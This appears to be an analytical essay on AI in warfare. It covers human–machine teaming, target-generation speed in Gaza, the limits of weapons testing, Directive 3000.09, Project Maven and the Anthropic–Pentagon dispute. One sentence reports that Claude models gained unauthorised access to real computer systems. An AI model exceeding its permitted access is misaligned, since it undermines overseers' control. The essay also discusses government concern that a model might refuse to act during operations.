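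His method is also slow to pick up new weapons. The journalist Katrina Manson has written a history of Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for applying AI to targeting. In Bateman and Manson's podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (2026), she discusses fully autonomous weapons that are already in testing. King may well be right that data processing has mattered more so far, but that may not hold over the next ten years.

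### Is the software a team-mate?

Armed forces often describe people and AI systems as members of one team. King calls this idea a form of fetishism, a concept he borrows from Karl Marx. Marx thought that people in a market economy treat a coat's value as a property of the coat and lose sight of the workers who made it. According to King, people do something similar when they watch a program produce a result and credit the program with work that humans did.

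King's description of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, shows how much human labour an AI program can require. A team at DeepMind built the program and trained it on 150,000 games, though observers marvelled at one of its moves as something no human would play. A targeting program is likewise a tool that a human team uses, and people must supply its data, revise it and repair it for as long as it runs. King also thinks that AI demands more skilled operators. If he is right, Crogan's worry about skills that nobody practises becomes more pressing.

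This is close to Suchman and Weber's view, since they also deny that a machine acts by itself. Yet King lists Suchman among the scholars who expect AI to automate weapons, which leaves out most of her argument. Their real disagreement is over how the software affects the people around it. King describes armies reorganising themselves to use AI, but calling it a "tool" suggests that the armies' purposes stay the same. Suchman and Weber expect a new arrangement to change what the people in it can do and notice.

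An example from Gaza supports Suchman and Weber. The Israeli army used Lavender, a decision-support system, to identify people it believed were associated with Hamas. According to *Human-Machine Teaming's Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, foot soldiers were easier to find quickly than senior commanders and soon dominated the lists. This could have happened without any general deciding that killing foot soldiers was the best way to win. RUSI's analysis is tentative, and King could reply that the generals were free to ignore the lists or ask for different ones. The generals did have that freedom, but a tool that makes one kind of attack much easier than another still affects which attacks an army carries out.

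### Companies inside the headquarters

President Eisenhower used the phrase "military-industrial complex" to describe the close ties between the armed forces and arms manufacturers. In the Cold War, a manufacturer delivered a finished tank and the army trained soldiers to use it. From the 1990s, private companies also ran dining halls, provided technical support and guarded people. *Robot Wars* describes a different relationship, in which companies such as Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services supply software, data and expertise. These need constant revision as a war changes, so the companies' programmers and data scientists work inside operational headquarters, next to the officers.

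King calls this partnership a *military-tech complex*. It worries him more than killer robots do, because private companies are gaining influence over how states fight. In Ukraine, he writes, the armed forces have needed Google, Microsoft, Palantir, Anduril and the satellite service Starlink as well as their traditional allies. The tech industry has also depended on the armed forces. The historian Lawrence Freedman, in a review that shares the book's title, *AI, Automation, and War* (2026), highlights King's point that military contracts helped to start the digital revolution.

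Militaries were sending programmers to the front earlier than King's account suggests. Jon Lindsay, in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, quotes the computer scientist David Parnas, who wrote in 1985 that helicopters carried programmers out to Navy ships to modify software. Parnas also mentioned debugging notes on the walls of trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam. The difference now seems to be that more of an army's knowledge of its enemy passes through software that a company owns and keeps changing.

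A commander who uses a company's targeting software has to trust the company as well as the program. A gun changes little between inspection and firing, but if the company revises its software overnight, the software may propose different buildings the next day. The commander therefore depends on how carefully the company checks its revisions, whether it tells her about them, and whether it will keep supplying her. Testing the program would not reveal any of these things, or the company's incentives. If the army renews a contract because the software finds many targets, the company has a reason to count targets but little reason to look for wrong ones.

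Armies may also lose the ability to change supplier. Suppose one company's software holds five years of an army's intelligence, and moving it elsewhere would take eighteen months. The army could choose to move in peacetime but not in the middle of a war. Luhmann would say that its trust has then become mere confidence, because it no longer has a choice. The company would have a good deal of power over the government that buys its software. King thinks the military-tech complex brings private political interests into national defence. Interests can also clash openly, as in the dispute between the Pentagon and the AI developer Anthropic, which Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* discusses.

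Citizens are further from the software than any commander. They never meet the engineer, and they hear about the system mostly from official spokesmen and chief executives. Bateman and Manson call the war in Iran the first full-scale AI war fought by the United States, but key details, including which decisions the military has automated and how well the AI performs, remain largely hidden. The public has little to go on except the reputation of the institutions that choose what to disclose. A related question, raised in Lawfare, is who is accountable when the handful of American companies that govern online speech also supply targeting infrastructure.

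### Twenty seconds for each target

Alnajar uses King's own material on Gaza as evidence against King's emphasis on human teams. The Israeli army identified between 50 and 100 targets a year before it used Gospel, another system that proposes targets, and 100 a day with it. Lavender raised the number to 428 a day, and officers had 20 seconds to confirm that a target was male before they authorised a strike. Alnajar concludes that at this speed people only approve what the algorithm has selected.

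The arithmetic supports him. At 20 seconds each, one officer could review 428 targets in under two and a half hours. At half an hour each, they would take 214 hours, or one eight-hour shift for about 27 officers. An army of any size can assign 27 officers, so the shortage of time resulted at least partly from decisions about how many people to assign and how many targets to attack.

The content of the check is as troubling as its length. The rule of distinction requires an attacker to establish that a person is a combatant. Checking that the target is male may reveal that the software has confused a man with his wife, but not that it has wrongly linked him to Hamas. Although a person is in the loop and the approval is recorded, the most important question, whether the target is a combatant, is left to the software.

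Jacobin puts the criticism more harshly, arguing that armies keep just enough procedural human control to deflect responsibility. The speed of the checks can't prove this claim about motive, because an army might keep a hurried check in the sincere belief that any check is better than none. In Tank's *Elke Schwarz*, the political theorist Elke Schwarz says that Lavender, Gospel and similar systems "marginalise human agency" by placing people in an accelerated chain of action that wears down their moral restraint. Her claim about effects seems plausible, but nobody can confirm it from the number of targets alone, because it concerns what happens to the officers over time.

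When commanders defer to AI, King writes in a line that Alnajar quotes, "that is a collective human choice". He is right about where the decision lies. Somebody in the army, not the software, set the limit of 20 seconds or allowed it to become normal, and an investigator should look for that person before blaming either the algorithm or the lieutenant at the screen. On King's view, an army also cannot excuse itself by pointing to its software.

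But it doesn't answer Alnajar's objection, which is that choosing to defer is different from exercising oversight. A patient who signs a consent form without reading it has made a choice, but that choice does nothing to check the surgeon. An army can likewise choose, as an institution, to have nobody examine its targets properly. Alnajar also complains that King mentions automation bias only once, never applies it to his own cases, and barely discusses international humanitarian law. The book's index lists two pages for the laws of armed conflict. King set out to describe how armed forces use AI, and his description is valuable, but it can't show that the human choices he found were good ones.

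### Where routine makes automation possible

Lindsay divides a decision into prediction and judgment to show which military decisions an organisation can hand over to AI. A program may *predict* a 70% chance of rain, but whether to take an umbrella also depends on how much somebody minds getting wet. Deciding what matters is *judgment*, and it remains a human task.

Full automation can work when people have decided in advance what to do, in the form "if X, then do Y", and have plenty of data for recognising X. A ride-hailing company automates routes and bills because it has standard maps and records of many earlier trips, but it leaves the passenger's safety on a crowded street to the driver. Lindsay calls the rules, shared standards and agreements behind such arrangements *institutions*, and he argues that how far they structure a task explains whether automating it will succeed.

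War usually lacks both the data and the agreement. Lindsay considers eight conditions under which machine learning suits a task, taken from the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. They include clearly definable goals, clear feedback and a situation that changes slowly. He finds war a poor fit for nearly all of them. Tolerance for error looks like the easiest condition to meet, because most commanders accept some missed targets and dead civilians as part of fighting. But that is a questionable reason to automate, since the civilians who suffer from the errors have not agreed to tolerate them.

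He therefore thinks AI is best suited to logistics, personnel, medicine and other orderly work that resembles civilian administration. This agrees with much of what King found. He and King also think that AI makes armed forces depend more on people, because somebody has to obtain the data, repair the software and settle disputes about what it should predict. King cites an earlier article by Lindsay and the economist Avi Goldfarb to support his own scepticism.

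An army can depend on more people and still give an officer only 20 seconds to approve a target. For example, a headquarters might have ten analysts who each spend an eight-hour day on one target. It then buys a system that needs 200 people to run, including engineers, data clerks and lawyers, and that proposes 400 targets a day for an officer to approve in 20 seconds each. The headquarters now needs twenty times as many people, but the time that anyone spends on a particular target before the attack has fallen from eight hours to 20 seconds. Lindsay warns that talk of a "man in the loop" overlooks how many loops a real software system contains. The people King describes work in most of those loops, while his critics focus on the one just before the weapon fires.

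Lindsay's theory also explains why an orderly institution may still be dangerous. An army can make its own work routine with standard forms, a fixed threshold and an agreed definition of a suspect, and this makes automation easier even if the definition is bad. He thinks one of the most promising political uses of AI is internal repression, particularly where the state watches people closely, privacy protections are weak and the rulers agree on whom they fear. Such a state has the data and the settled judgment that automation needs, but the people it watches have no reason to trust it.

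An enemy has good reason to disrupt the routine. Lindsay expects opponents of an AI-enabled army to corrupt its data and to move the fighting to places and kinds of target that the software wasn't trained on. An army can discipline its own staff and write strict contracts for its suppliers, but it can't make the enemy behave as it did in the training data.

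## Can a weapon's reliability be shown before it is used?

Armies can test a weapon before using it in war, and both Arkin's plan for a gradual introduction and ARI's certification scheme depend on such tests. But a test shows only how a system performed in the conditions the testers chose. Any claim about its performance in war is an inference from those results that holds only to the extent that conditions in the war resemble those in the test.

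### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose testers show a targeting system 300 vehicles, picked at random from the kinds it is meant to judge, and it makes no mistakes. Its true error rate may still be above zero. If the trials are independent and the system errs with probability *p* each time, the chance of 300 correct answers in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is about 0.049 for an error rate of 1%. A system with an error rate of 1% or more would therefore pass without a mistake less than one time in 20. This makes the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate about 1%. After any run without errors, the bound is roughly three divided by the number of trials.

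At the 428 targets a day that Alnajar reports for Lavender, a perfect test score that only bounds the error rate at 1% would still allow about four wrong targets a day. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a mistake, which would cost $3 billion if each trial used up a $1 million missile. Testers therefore rely heavily on simulation, and must also show that the simulation is realistic.

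The trials also have to be independent. If the testers photograph ten trucks 30 times each, and the software always gives the same answer for the same truck, they have run only ten independent trials, and the upper bound is about 26%.

### When conditions change

Suppose all 300 trials took place in clear weather, and the system never errs in clear weather but errs 20% of the time in smoke. If a quarter of the engagements in a war happen in smoke, the overall error rate is 0.75 × 0% + 0.25 × 20% = 5%, five times the bound. The testers calculated the bound correctly, but it applied only to clear weather.

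Testers could add smoke to the test. But if only 30 of the 300 trials involve smoke, a perfect score gives an upper bound of about 10% on the failure rate in smoke. Five conditions, each present or absent, such as smoke, snow and darkness, make 32 combinations, and testing each combination 300 times would take 9,600 trials.

This arithmetic still assumes that the conditions arise by chance, but an enemy chooses them. Suppose a pattern of paint makes the software mistake an ambulance for a rocket launcher, and one vehicle in 1,000 happens to carry a similar pattern. A random test of 300 vehicles has a 74% chance of missing the flaw. An enemy who discovers it can paint the pattern on every ambulance in a town and publicise the attacks that follow.

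The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), an order on the use of AI in national security, distinguishes reliability from robustness. It defines *reliability* as the ability to perform "as required, without failure, under given conditions", and *robustness* as the ability to maintain performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended conditions. A perfect score in 300 trials is evidence of reliability but provides little evidence of robustness.

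Testing is still very useful. A failed test is often more informative than a passed one, because a system that misidentifies trucks in a friendly trial is unlikely to do better against an enemy. Testers can also have a team play the enemy and try to fool the software.

Testing is more convincing when a weapon's task limits what the enemy can change. A missile has to fly fast towards a ship to hit it, and the ship's defences can look for that movement, so navies can test a ship's gun fairly convincingly. A fighter in a town can change his clothes, his route and the people he is with, so a weapon that hunts people may do well in tests but become less reliable as soon as the enemy adapts.

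### How missile accuracy became a fact

In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie asked how people came to accept accuracy figures for missiles that nobody had ever fired in a war.

The usual measure of a missile's accuracy is the *circular error probable*, the radius of a circle within which half the warheads should land. The US Air Force tested its long-range missiles by firing them, without nuclear warheads, from California to Kwajalein, an atoll in the Pacific. In a nuclear war they would have flown north over the Arctic to the Soviet Union. The difference in route mattered because the missiles steered by measuring their own acceleration with instruments that cannot sense gravity. Gravity varies slightly from place to place, so the guidance system needed a stored model of it.

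If the model was wrong along the northern route, all the warheads would drift in roughly the same direction. If half of them land within 200 metres of a point that is 500 metres from the target, at least half miss by 300 metres or more, even though they land as close together as they did in the Pacific.

Critics made this objection publicly in the early 1980s. Guidance specialists replied that satellites and surveys had mapped the earth's gravity well enough to keep such an error small. MacKenzie showed that accuracy became an accepted fact once enough people with authority agreed to treat a flight to Kwajalein as similar to a flight to the Soviet Union, but he did not conclude that the missiles were inaccurate. Some of those who rejected this comparison had interests of their own, such as supporters of the manned bomber, which competed with missiles for money.

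Trevor Pinch, another sociologist of technology, later argued more generally that every test depends on a judgement that it resembles real use, and that running more tests of the same kind cannot settle whether that judgement is right.

MacKenzie also described who tends to doubt a technology, in a curve he called the *certainty trough*. People who produce the knowledge about a technology are fairly uncertain, because they know about the awkward results and the assumptions behind the figures. People who reject the programme or favour a rival are very uncertain. Users and managers who are committed to the technology but did not do the measuring doubt it least, and they form the trough between the other two groups.

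The commander who gets her software from a company is in this trough. She sees a probability on a screen, while an engineer nearby knows how few examples it rests on. The curve is a sketch based on historical research, so it can't predict how certain any particular officer will be. Makers may also keep their doubts to themselves because they have products to sell. Even so, the curve suggests that the people who tested a system should explain their doubts directly to the people who will use it before an army relies on it.

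### Counting Patriot's hits

War should be the most realistic test of a weapon, but people may still disagree about the result. Harry Collins and Trevor Pinch describe such a case in *The Golem at Large* (1998). In the 1991 Gulf War, American Patriot missiles were used against the Scud missiles that Iraq fired at Saudi Arabia and Israel, and estimates of the Patriots' success varied enormously.

| Who | Estimate | Basis |
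|---|---|---|
| General Norman Schwarzkopf, January 1991 | 33 of 33 Scuds destroyed | Reports during the fighting |
| President George H. W. Bush, February 1991 | 41 of 42 Scuds intercepted | Reports during the fighting |
| US Army, 1992 | About 70% success in Saudi Arabia and 40% in Israel | A revised review of the records |
| Congress's audit agency, the GAO, 1992 | About 9% of engagements | Only cases with the strongest evidence of a destroyed warhead |
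| Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT | Possibly close to zero | Television footage, studied frame by frame |

The estimates differed partly because people were counting different things. A Patriot might explode near a Scud, break up its body, push it off course or destroy its warhead. Only destroying the warhead reliably prevents an explosion on the ground. An Army general later told Congress that when the president said "intercepted", he meant that a Patriot and a Scud had crossed paths in the sky.

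The evidence was also poor. Iraq had lengthened its Scuds to increase their range, and many broke up as they fell. Neither the crews nor people watching the footage could easily tell which piece held the warhead. Postol's critics objected that television cameras were too slow to record an interception, since at 30 frames a second, an object moving at 2,100 metres a second travels 70 metres between frames. Craters were ambiguous too, because falling debris does damage even when the warhead is gone.

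The GAO's 9% is the share of Patriot engagements with strong evidence that a warhead was destroyed, so the true success rate could have been higher. But nobody had good evidence for the near-perfect scores announced during the war, which the public heard first. Experts could not agree on whether one missile had hit another over a city full of cameras, and an army will find it even harder to establish how often its software picked the wrong person in a building that the strike destroyed.

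On 25 February 1991 a Scud missile hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. A software fault kept the Patriot battery there from firing. The software counted time in tenths of a second, which cannot be stored exactly in binary, so a tiny error grew for as long as the system ran. After 100 hours the clock was wrong by about a third of a second. A Scud travels more than 500 metres in that time, so the radar searched for it in the wrong place.

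The designers had expected crews to run Patriot for a few hours at a time and then move. After eight hours the error was still too small to matter, so even 300 successful eight-hour trials would not have revealed it. In 2003 Patriot failed in the opposite way, by firing on friendly aircraft.

### Why predictability is not enough

Soldiers depend on one another with much less evidence than 300 trials. In *"Trust but Verify"* (2018, *Journal of Military Ethics*), Heather Roff and David Danks explain this by distinguishing two kinds of trust. One rests only on predictability, as when a soldier trusts her rifle because it has fired every time. The other, which soldiers have in each other, rests on understanding a person's values, beliefs and dispositions.

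The second kind also covers situations that nobody has seen before. Suppose a soldier loses sight of a comrade in a burning village. She has never seen him in such a place, but she knows what he cares about and how he thinks, so she is confident that he will not shoot at a family running from a house.

Roff and Danks argue that trust in autonomous weapons has to rest on knowing what the weapon is disposed to do. A truly autonomous weapon adapts to changing circumstances, so its behaviour in war will not be predictable enough for soldiers to base their trust on predictability. But the way armed forces buy weapons and train with them gives soldiers no chance to learn a weapon's dispositions, so the article considers changes to procurement and training.

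A weapon that behaves more flexibly is more useful in unforeseen situations, but its past behaviour, including in tests, is a poorer guide to what it will do in them.

The dilemma doesn't apply to every autonomous weapon. A ship's gun in automatic mode follows narrow, fairly stable rules, and its crew may need only predictability. The dilemma applies most to swarms and to weapons that search a wide area for different kinds of target.

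The proposed remedy, having soldiers train with a weapon for months, is also doubtful. They may learn how it behaves, but only in exercises, which are test conditions too, and a software update can change its behavior overnight. They may also come to believe the weapon has values, when it only tends to behave in certain ways. Soldiers can misplace their trust in each other as well, since the men who beat civilians in Iraq presumably had comrades who trusted them. But a soldier can at least ask a comrade what he would do and why, and judge his answer against what she knows of him.

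### Directive 3000.09

American policy deals with these problems mainly through a directive that the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in weapon systems*, sets conditions for developing and using autonomous weapons but does not ban them.

Developers must rigorously verify the hardware and software, then test the whole weapon realistically and show that it works as intended against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask for further instructions. If its software changes, for example through continued learning, the weapon must be tested again. On paper, these requirements answer much of the criticism that tests ignore changing conditions, but testers still cannot know which countermeasures the next enemy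 will think of.

Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them. Exemptions include operator-supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. The deputy secretary can waive the review for an urgent military need. Congress has since added a provision on notifying it of such waivers, recorded in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

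The 2023 revision lengthened the document from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group to guide officials through the process. According to Breaking Defense, it imposed no major new limits. Supporters saw it mainly as helping developers of such weapons who had found the old process unclear.

Whether a weapon needs the senior review depends on how officials classify it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a swarm that a brigade sends against a particular formation of tanks. If an operator has selected that formation, the swarm is semi-autonomous and therefore exempt. But if the tanks have scattered before the swarm arrives, it has to search for them one by one, and it is unclear whether the operator's selection still covers what it attacks.

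Whether a weapon is classed as autonomous can also depend on the rules for using it. Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as able to carry out a whole mission under a supervisor, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each attack. An army could drop that rule without changing the drone, and any error rate measured with an operator checking each target would then no longer apply.

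The directive also does not cover cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines or systems that are not weapons (Congressional Research Service, 2026). On a plain reading, it excludes software that only ranks targets for people.

The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A 2018 US government paper called "appropriate" a flexible term. It is flexible because a ship under missile attack and a patrol in a town need different kinds of human involvement. Human judgement also does not require manual control, since an officer may exercise it before switching a weapon on.

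Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revision for repeating the 2012 phrase instead of clarifying it. The vague wording is also a problem for testers, who can measure whether a stop button works within two seconds but have no standard for judgement unless somebody has decided how much is appropriate for a particular weapon.

### The update ordered in 2026

The directive did not change in 2025. On 5 June 2026 the White House memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days, by early September, and then review it every year. As of late November there seems to be no public report of a new version, so the 2023 text is probably still in force.

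A week after the order, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the danger of a rapid update. He asked how the department would reduce the risks of any revision that put weapons into service faster, shortened their testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement. The memorandum calls for rigorous testing and standard methods of evaluating AI, so it does not openly lower the standard. But it also describes the policies of earlier governments as "undue bureaucracy".

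A Senate committee's draft defence bill would write the existing wording into law by requiring the department to ensure "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. This would make the phrase harder to remove but would not clarify what it means.

The pressure for speed is plainer in the military's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the doctrine describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and the possibility that warfare will require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Both accounts can be true, since the official was describing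 current systems and the doctrine concerns future ones.

In September Hegseth ordered preparations for a new command for autonomous warfare. The office in charge is to try out a way of buying weapons that emphasises "rapid testing and fielding", according to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

A Pentagon memorandum on weapons against drones raises MacKenzie's question about similarity again. According to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, officials must use earlier test data to speed up "comparable decisions". They need not repeat a safety review of the same system in the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. This is sensible where the cases are alike, and the targets are drones rather than people. But the rules make it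 easier to find two cases similar than different, because officials must give written reasons for refusing a request and must treat delay as an operational risk.

Monitoring a weapon after it enters service could catch changes that its tests missed. A GAO survey published in October 2026 suggests that the Pentagon may not always do this. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the GAO questioned officials on ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system in service. The office that helps teach the department's guidelines had filled three of its ten posts. Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. The uncertainty about monitoring is more worrying than the identified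 risks, because a careful team should identify risks.

### "Not reliable enough"

Developers of general AI models have also had to say whether their products are fit for weapons. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, gave the company's answer on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He wrote that today's frontier AI systems, the most capable general models, are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He supported partially autonomous weapons, such as those in Ukraine, and thought fully autonomous ones might one day be critical for national defence. He also said the department had declined his offer of joint research to make the models more reliable.

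The Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says* reports that the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, had written earlier the same day that the department did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the dispute was more about who should decide than about what to build. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, an under-secretary at the department, accused Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, of wanting to control the military personally.

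After the refusal, Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and the company sued. In court, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government raised another kind of unreliability, that a model might refuse to cooperate during an operation and people could die as a result. As evidence, it said that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had claimed a possible operation would break its terms of use. The second point is hard to reconcile with Amodei's statement that his company had never objected to particular military operations.

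Both sides therefore used the word "reliable", but Amodei was concerned with whether a model chooses correctly and the government with whether it acts at all. A model that answers all of 1,000 requests and gets 50 wrong is fully reliable in the government's sense but dangerously unreliable in Amodei's. Training it to refuse when unsure may reduce its mistakes but also make it fail to respond when a commander needs it. An army needs to know how often a model makes mistakes and how often it fails to respond, and removing a company's restrictions improves only the rate of response.

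The courts have ruled on the government's powers, not on whether the models are good enough for weapons. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety, and called the government's record "slim" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one (The Straits Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic*). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and in late November Morse thought it probably would (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

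Anthropic's position fits MacKenzie's curve, since the maker expressed more doubt than the customer. The warning is somewhat credible because a company seldom tells a major customer that its product is unfit for a purpose. But Anthropic also has a reputation for caution to protect, and Amodei's statement contains no error rates or test results that an outsider could check. Anthropic also reported in July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents, though these did not involve weapons.

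General models are also harder to test than ship defences because their makers design them for almost any task. Testers of a ship's gun can start with a list of the missiles and aircraft it will have to shoot down. Before anyone can run 300 trials of a general model, someone has to specify which weapon it will control, where it will operate and what counts as an error. For a weapon that attacks people, counting errors requires knowing which people in the test it could lawfully have attacked.

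## Can automated systems tell who may be attacked?

The errors of a weapon that attacks people are hard to count, partly because "accurate" can refer to three abilities. A weapon may accurately *hit the chosen point*. Software may accurately *recognise an object*, such as a truck or a rifle. A person or a machine may accurately *judge whether somebody is a lawful target*, which is what the rule of distinction requires.

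After a missile strike on a pickup truck carrying four men, an engineer can measure how far the crater is from the aim point and compare the software's label with the wreck. Neither check shows whether the men were fighters or farmers, so a strike that lands within a metre of a correctly identified truck may still kill four farmers.

Suchman argues in *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy* (2020) that military claims of precision depend on confusing the ability to hit a designated target with the ability to identify who may be attacked. Officials cite how closely a weapon strikes its target as if this showed that they were attacking the right people. Better guidance doesn't resolve the legal question of how those people came to be targets.

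Her title refers to MacKenzie's history of missile guidance. The dispute he describes was about whether a warhead would land on a Soviet missile silo, since nobody doubted that the target was a silo. In a drone war, the missile usually lands where the crew aims it, and the doubt is about who is there.

Intelligence agencies have tried to resolve this doubt with more data. In 2013 Letitia Long, who then ran the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, promoted "activity-based intelligence", which uses behaviour to find enemies who look like everyone else. Cameras film a district for weeks, and software tracks activity as movement, which it detects from changes between video frames. Analysts learn what a normal day looks like and investigate departures from it. Suchman objects that this approach is better suited to what software can detect than to deciding who may be attacked. A car leaving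 a village at three in the morning is unusual whether it is carrying a bomb or a woman in labour.

Her distinction is sound, though hitting the chosen point still matters a great deal to people nearby. Her stronger claim, that automating the analysis "can only" make such operations worse, doesn't follow from the confusion she identifies. Precision figures don't settle the legal question of who may be attacked, but some other kind of data might help people answer it.

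### Why a good classifier can flag mostly the wrong people

Suppose an army wants to find 10,000 fighters among 1,000,000 people, and its software gives everyone a score. The software flags 90% of the fighters and only 1% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Other people | 9,900 | 980,100 | 990,000 |
| Total | 18,900 | 981,100 | 1,000,000 |

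Of the 18,900 people flagged, 9,000 (about 48%) are fighters. A name picked at random from the list is more likely to belong to someone who isn't a fighter, because other people outnumber fighters by 99 to 1, and 1% of them is a larger group than 90% of the fighters.

The company that sold the software could truthfully advertise that the software finds 90% of fighters, or that it classifies 98.9% of people correctly. The higher figure means very little, since software that flagged nobody would be right about 99% of people. A commander needs to know what share of the people the software flags are fighters. To raise that share to 90% without missing more fighters, the engineers would have to cut false alarms from 1% of people who aren't fighters to about 0.1%.

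The same software would produce a much more accurate list in a different place. If a commander used it on 1,000 people in a line of trenches, and 950 of them were fighters, it would flag an average of 855 fighters and 0.5 non-fighters. Almost everyone on the list would be a fighter, mainly because the commander had chosen a place where almost everyone was a fighter.

Rarity also makes the software harder to train. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google who was then advising the Pentagon, said in 2017 that AI could handle traffic far more easily than terrorism because daily traffic provides plenty of examples. An army looking for a few fighters in a large population therefore has few examples for training its software, which could mistake many other people for fighters.

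### Strikes on patterns of behaviour

Before American forces had much AI, they were already attacking unidentified people whose behaviour fit certain patterns. In these attacks, called signature strikes, machines collected video and phone records, but people decided which behaviour was suspicious and when to fire.

To show how little such precision reveals, Suchman cites the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's count of 3,341 deaths in drone attacks in Pakistan from 2004 to 2015. The dead include 52 high-value targets (1.6%), 534 civilians and 190 children. The remaining 2,565 people, about 77%, are in a category called "other".

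These figures cover all known drone attacks, not just signature strikes. Many of the "others" may have been ordinary fighters, so more than 52 of the dead may have been lawful targets. But nobody can calculate how often the crews were wrong if three-quarters of the dead are unidentified.

Better cameras may not prevent such mistakes. In 2010, US forces in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, killed 23 unarmed civilians whom drone crews, analysts and ground troops had together mistaken for a threat. Suchman cites the security scholar Lauren Wilcox, who thinks clearer images are unlikely to change the minds of people who already see those they are watching as dangerous.

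All of this evidence concerns human judgement. The Pakistan figures end two years before the Pentagon began its main programme to automate the analysis of drone video, so they can't show that automation made matters worse. But they suggest a problem for any software that learns from such decisions, because nobody knows which decisions were right.

### What Project Maven recognised

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in April 2017 because analysts could not keep up with the video from its drones. People labelled 150,000 images using 38 categories of object, and software learned from them to find similar objects in new footage, draw boxes round them and record their coordinates. Suchman picks out the phrase "ISIS pickup truck" from the language around the project, which suggested that the software could do more than recognise objects. Software can learn to recognise a pickup truck by its appearance,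 but whether the truck belongs to Islamic State is a fact about its owner.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes the US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, in October 2019. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that American observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, and helicopters hit the vehicle. A survivor, Barakat, said that he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. His friends died and he lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim that it had harmed civilians and never released the results of a second review.

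The software correctly detected a vehicle on the road, and a person decided that the vehicle was a threat. The detection still affected what happened, because a commander can't order an attack on a vehicle that nobody has noticed.

Shabibi also examines Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017, and finds no evidence that it reduced harm to civilians, which is a fair reply to advocates who say it did. The investigation's subtitle also links Maven's introduction to increased civilian harm, but this link is much less certain. In *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump*, Oladipo (2026) notes that in 2017 the Pentagon also lowered the threshold for drone strikes there, let less senior commanders authorise them and relaxed the standard of certainty about civilian casualties. Any of these changes could have increased deaths without AI.

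Few measured results exist for the software itself, and they are not very good. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) cites Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's figure fell below 30%. In 2021, an experimental Air Force targeting program was right only about 25% of the time in real conditions although its confidence score was 90%, so an officer who trusted that score would have greatly underestimated its errors.

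These figures cover recognising objects, which is easier than telling who may be attacked, and people were still better at it than the software. The figures are at least two years old, and image recognition has improved since. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) reports that the Pentagon and its main contractor, Palantir, declined to comment on how Maven has performed in the Iran war, so outsiders cannot tell how much Maven's image recognition has improved.

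Maven has since grown into Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals on one screen, classifies targets and recommends weapons. Palantir took over from Google, the first contractor, which let its contract lapse after more than 3,000 employees protested. In March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven an official long-term programme and told all branches of the armed forces to adopt it by September.

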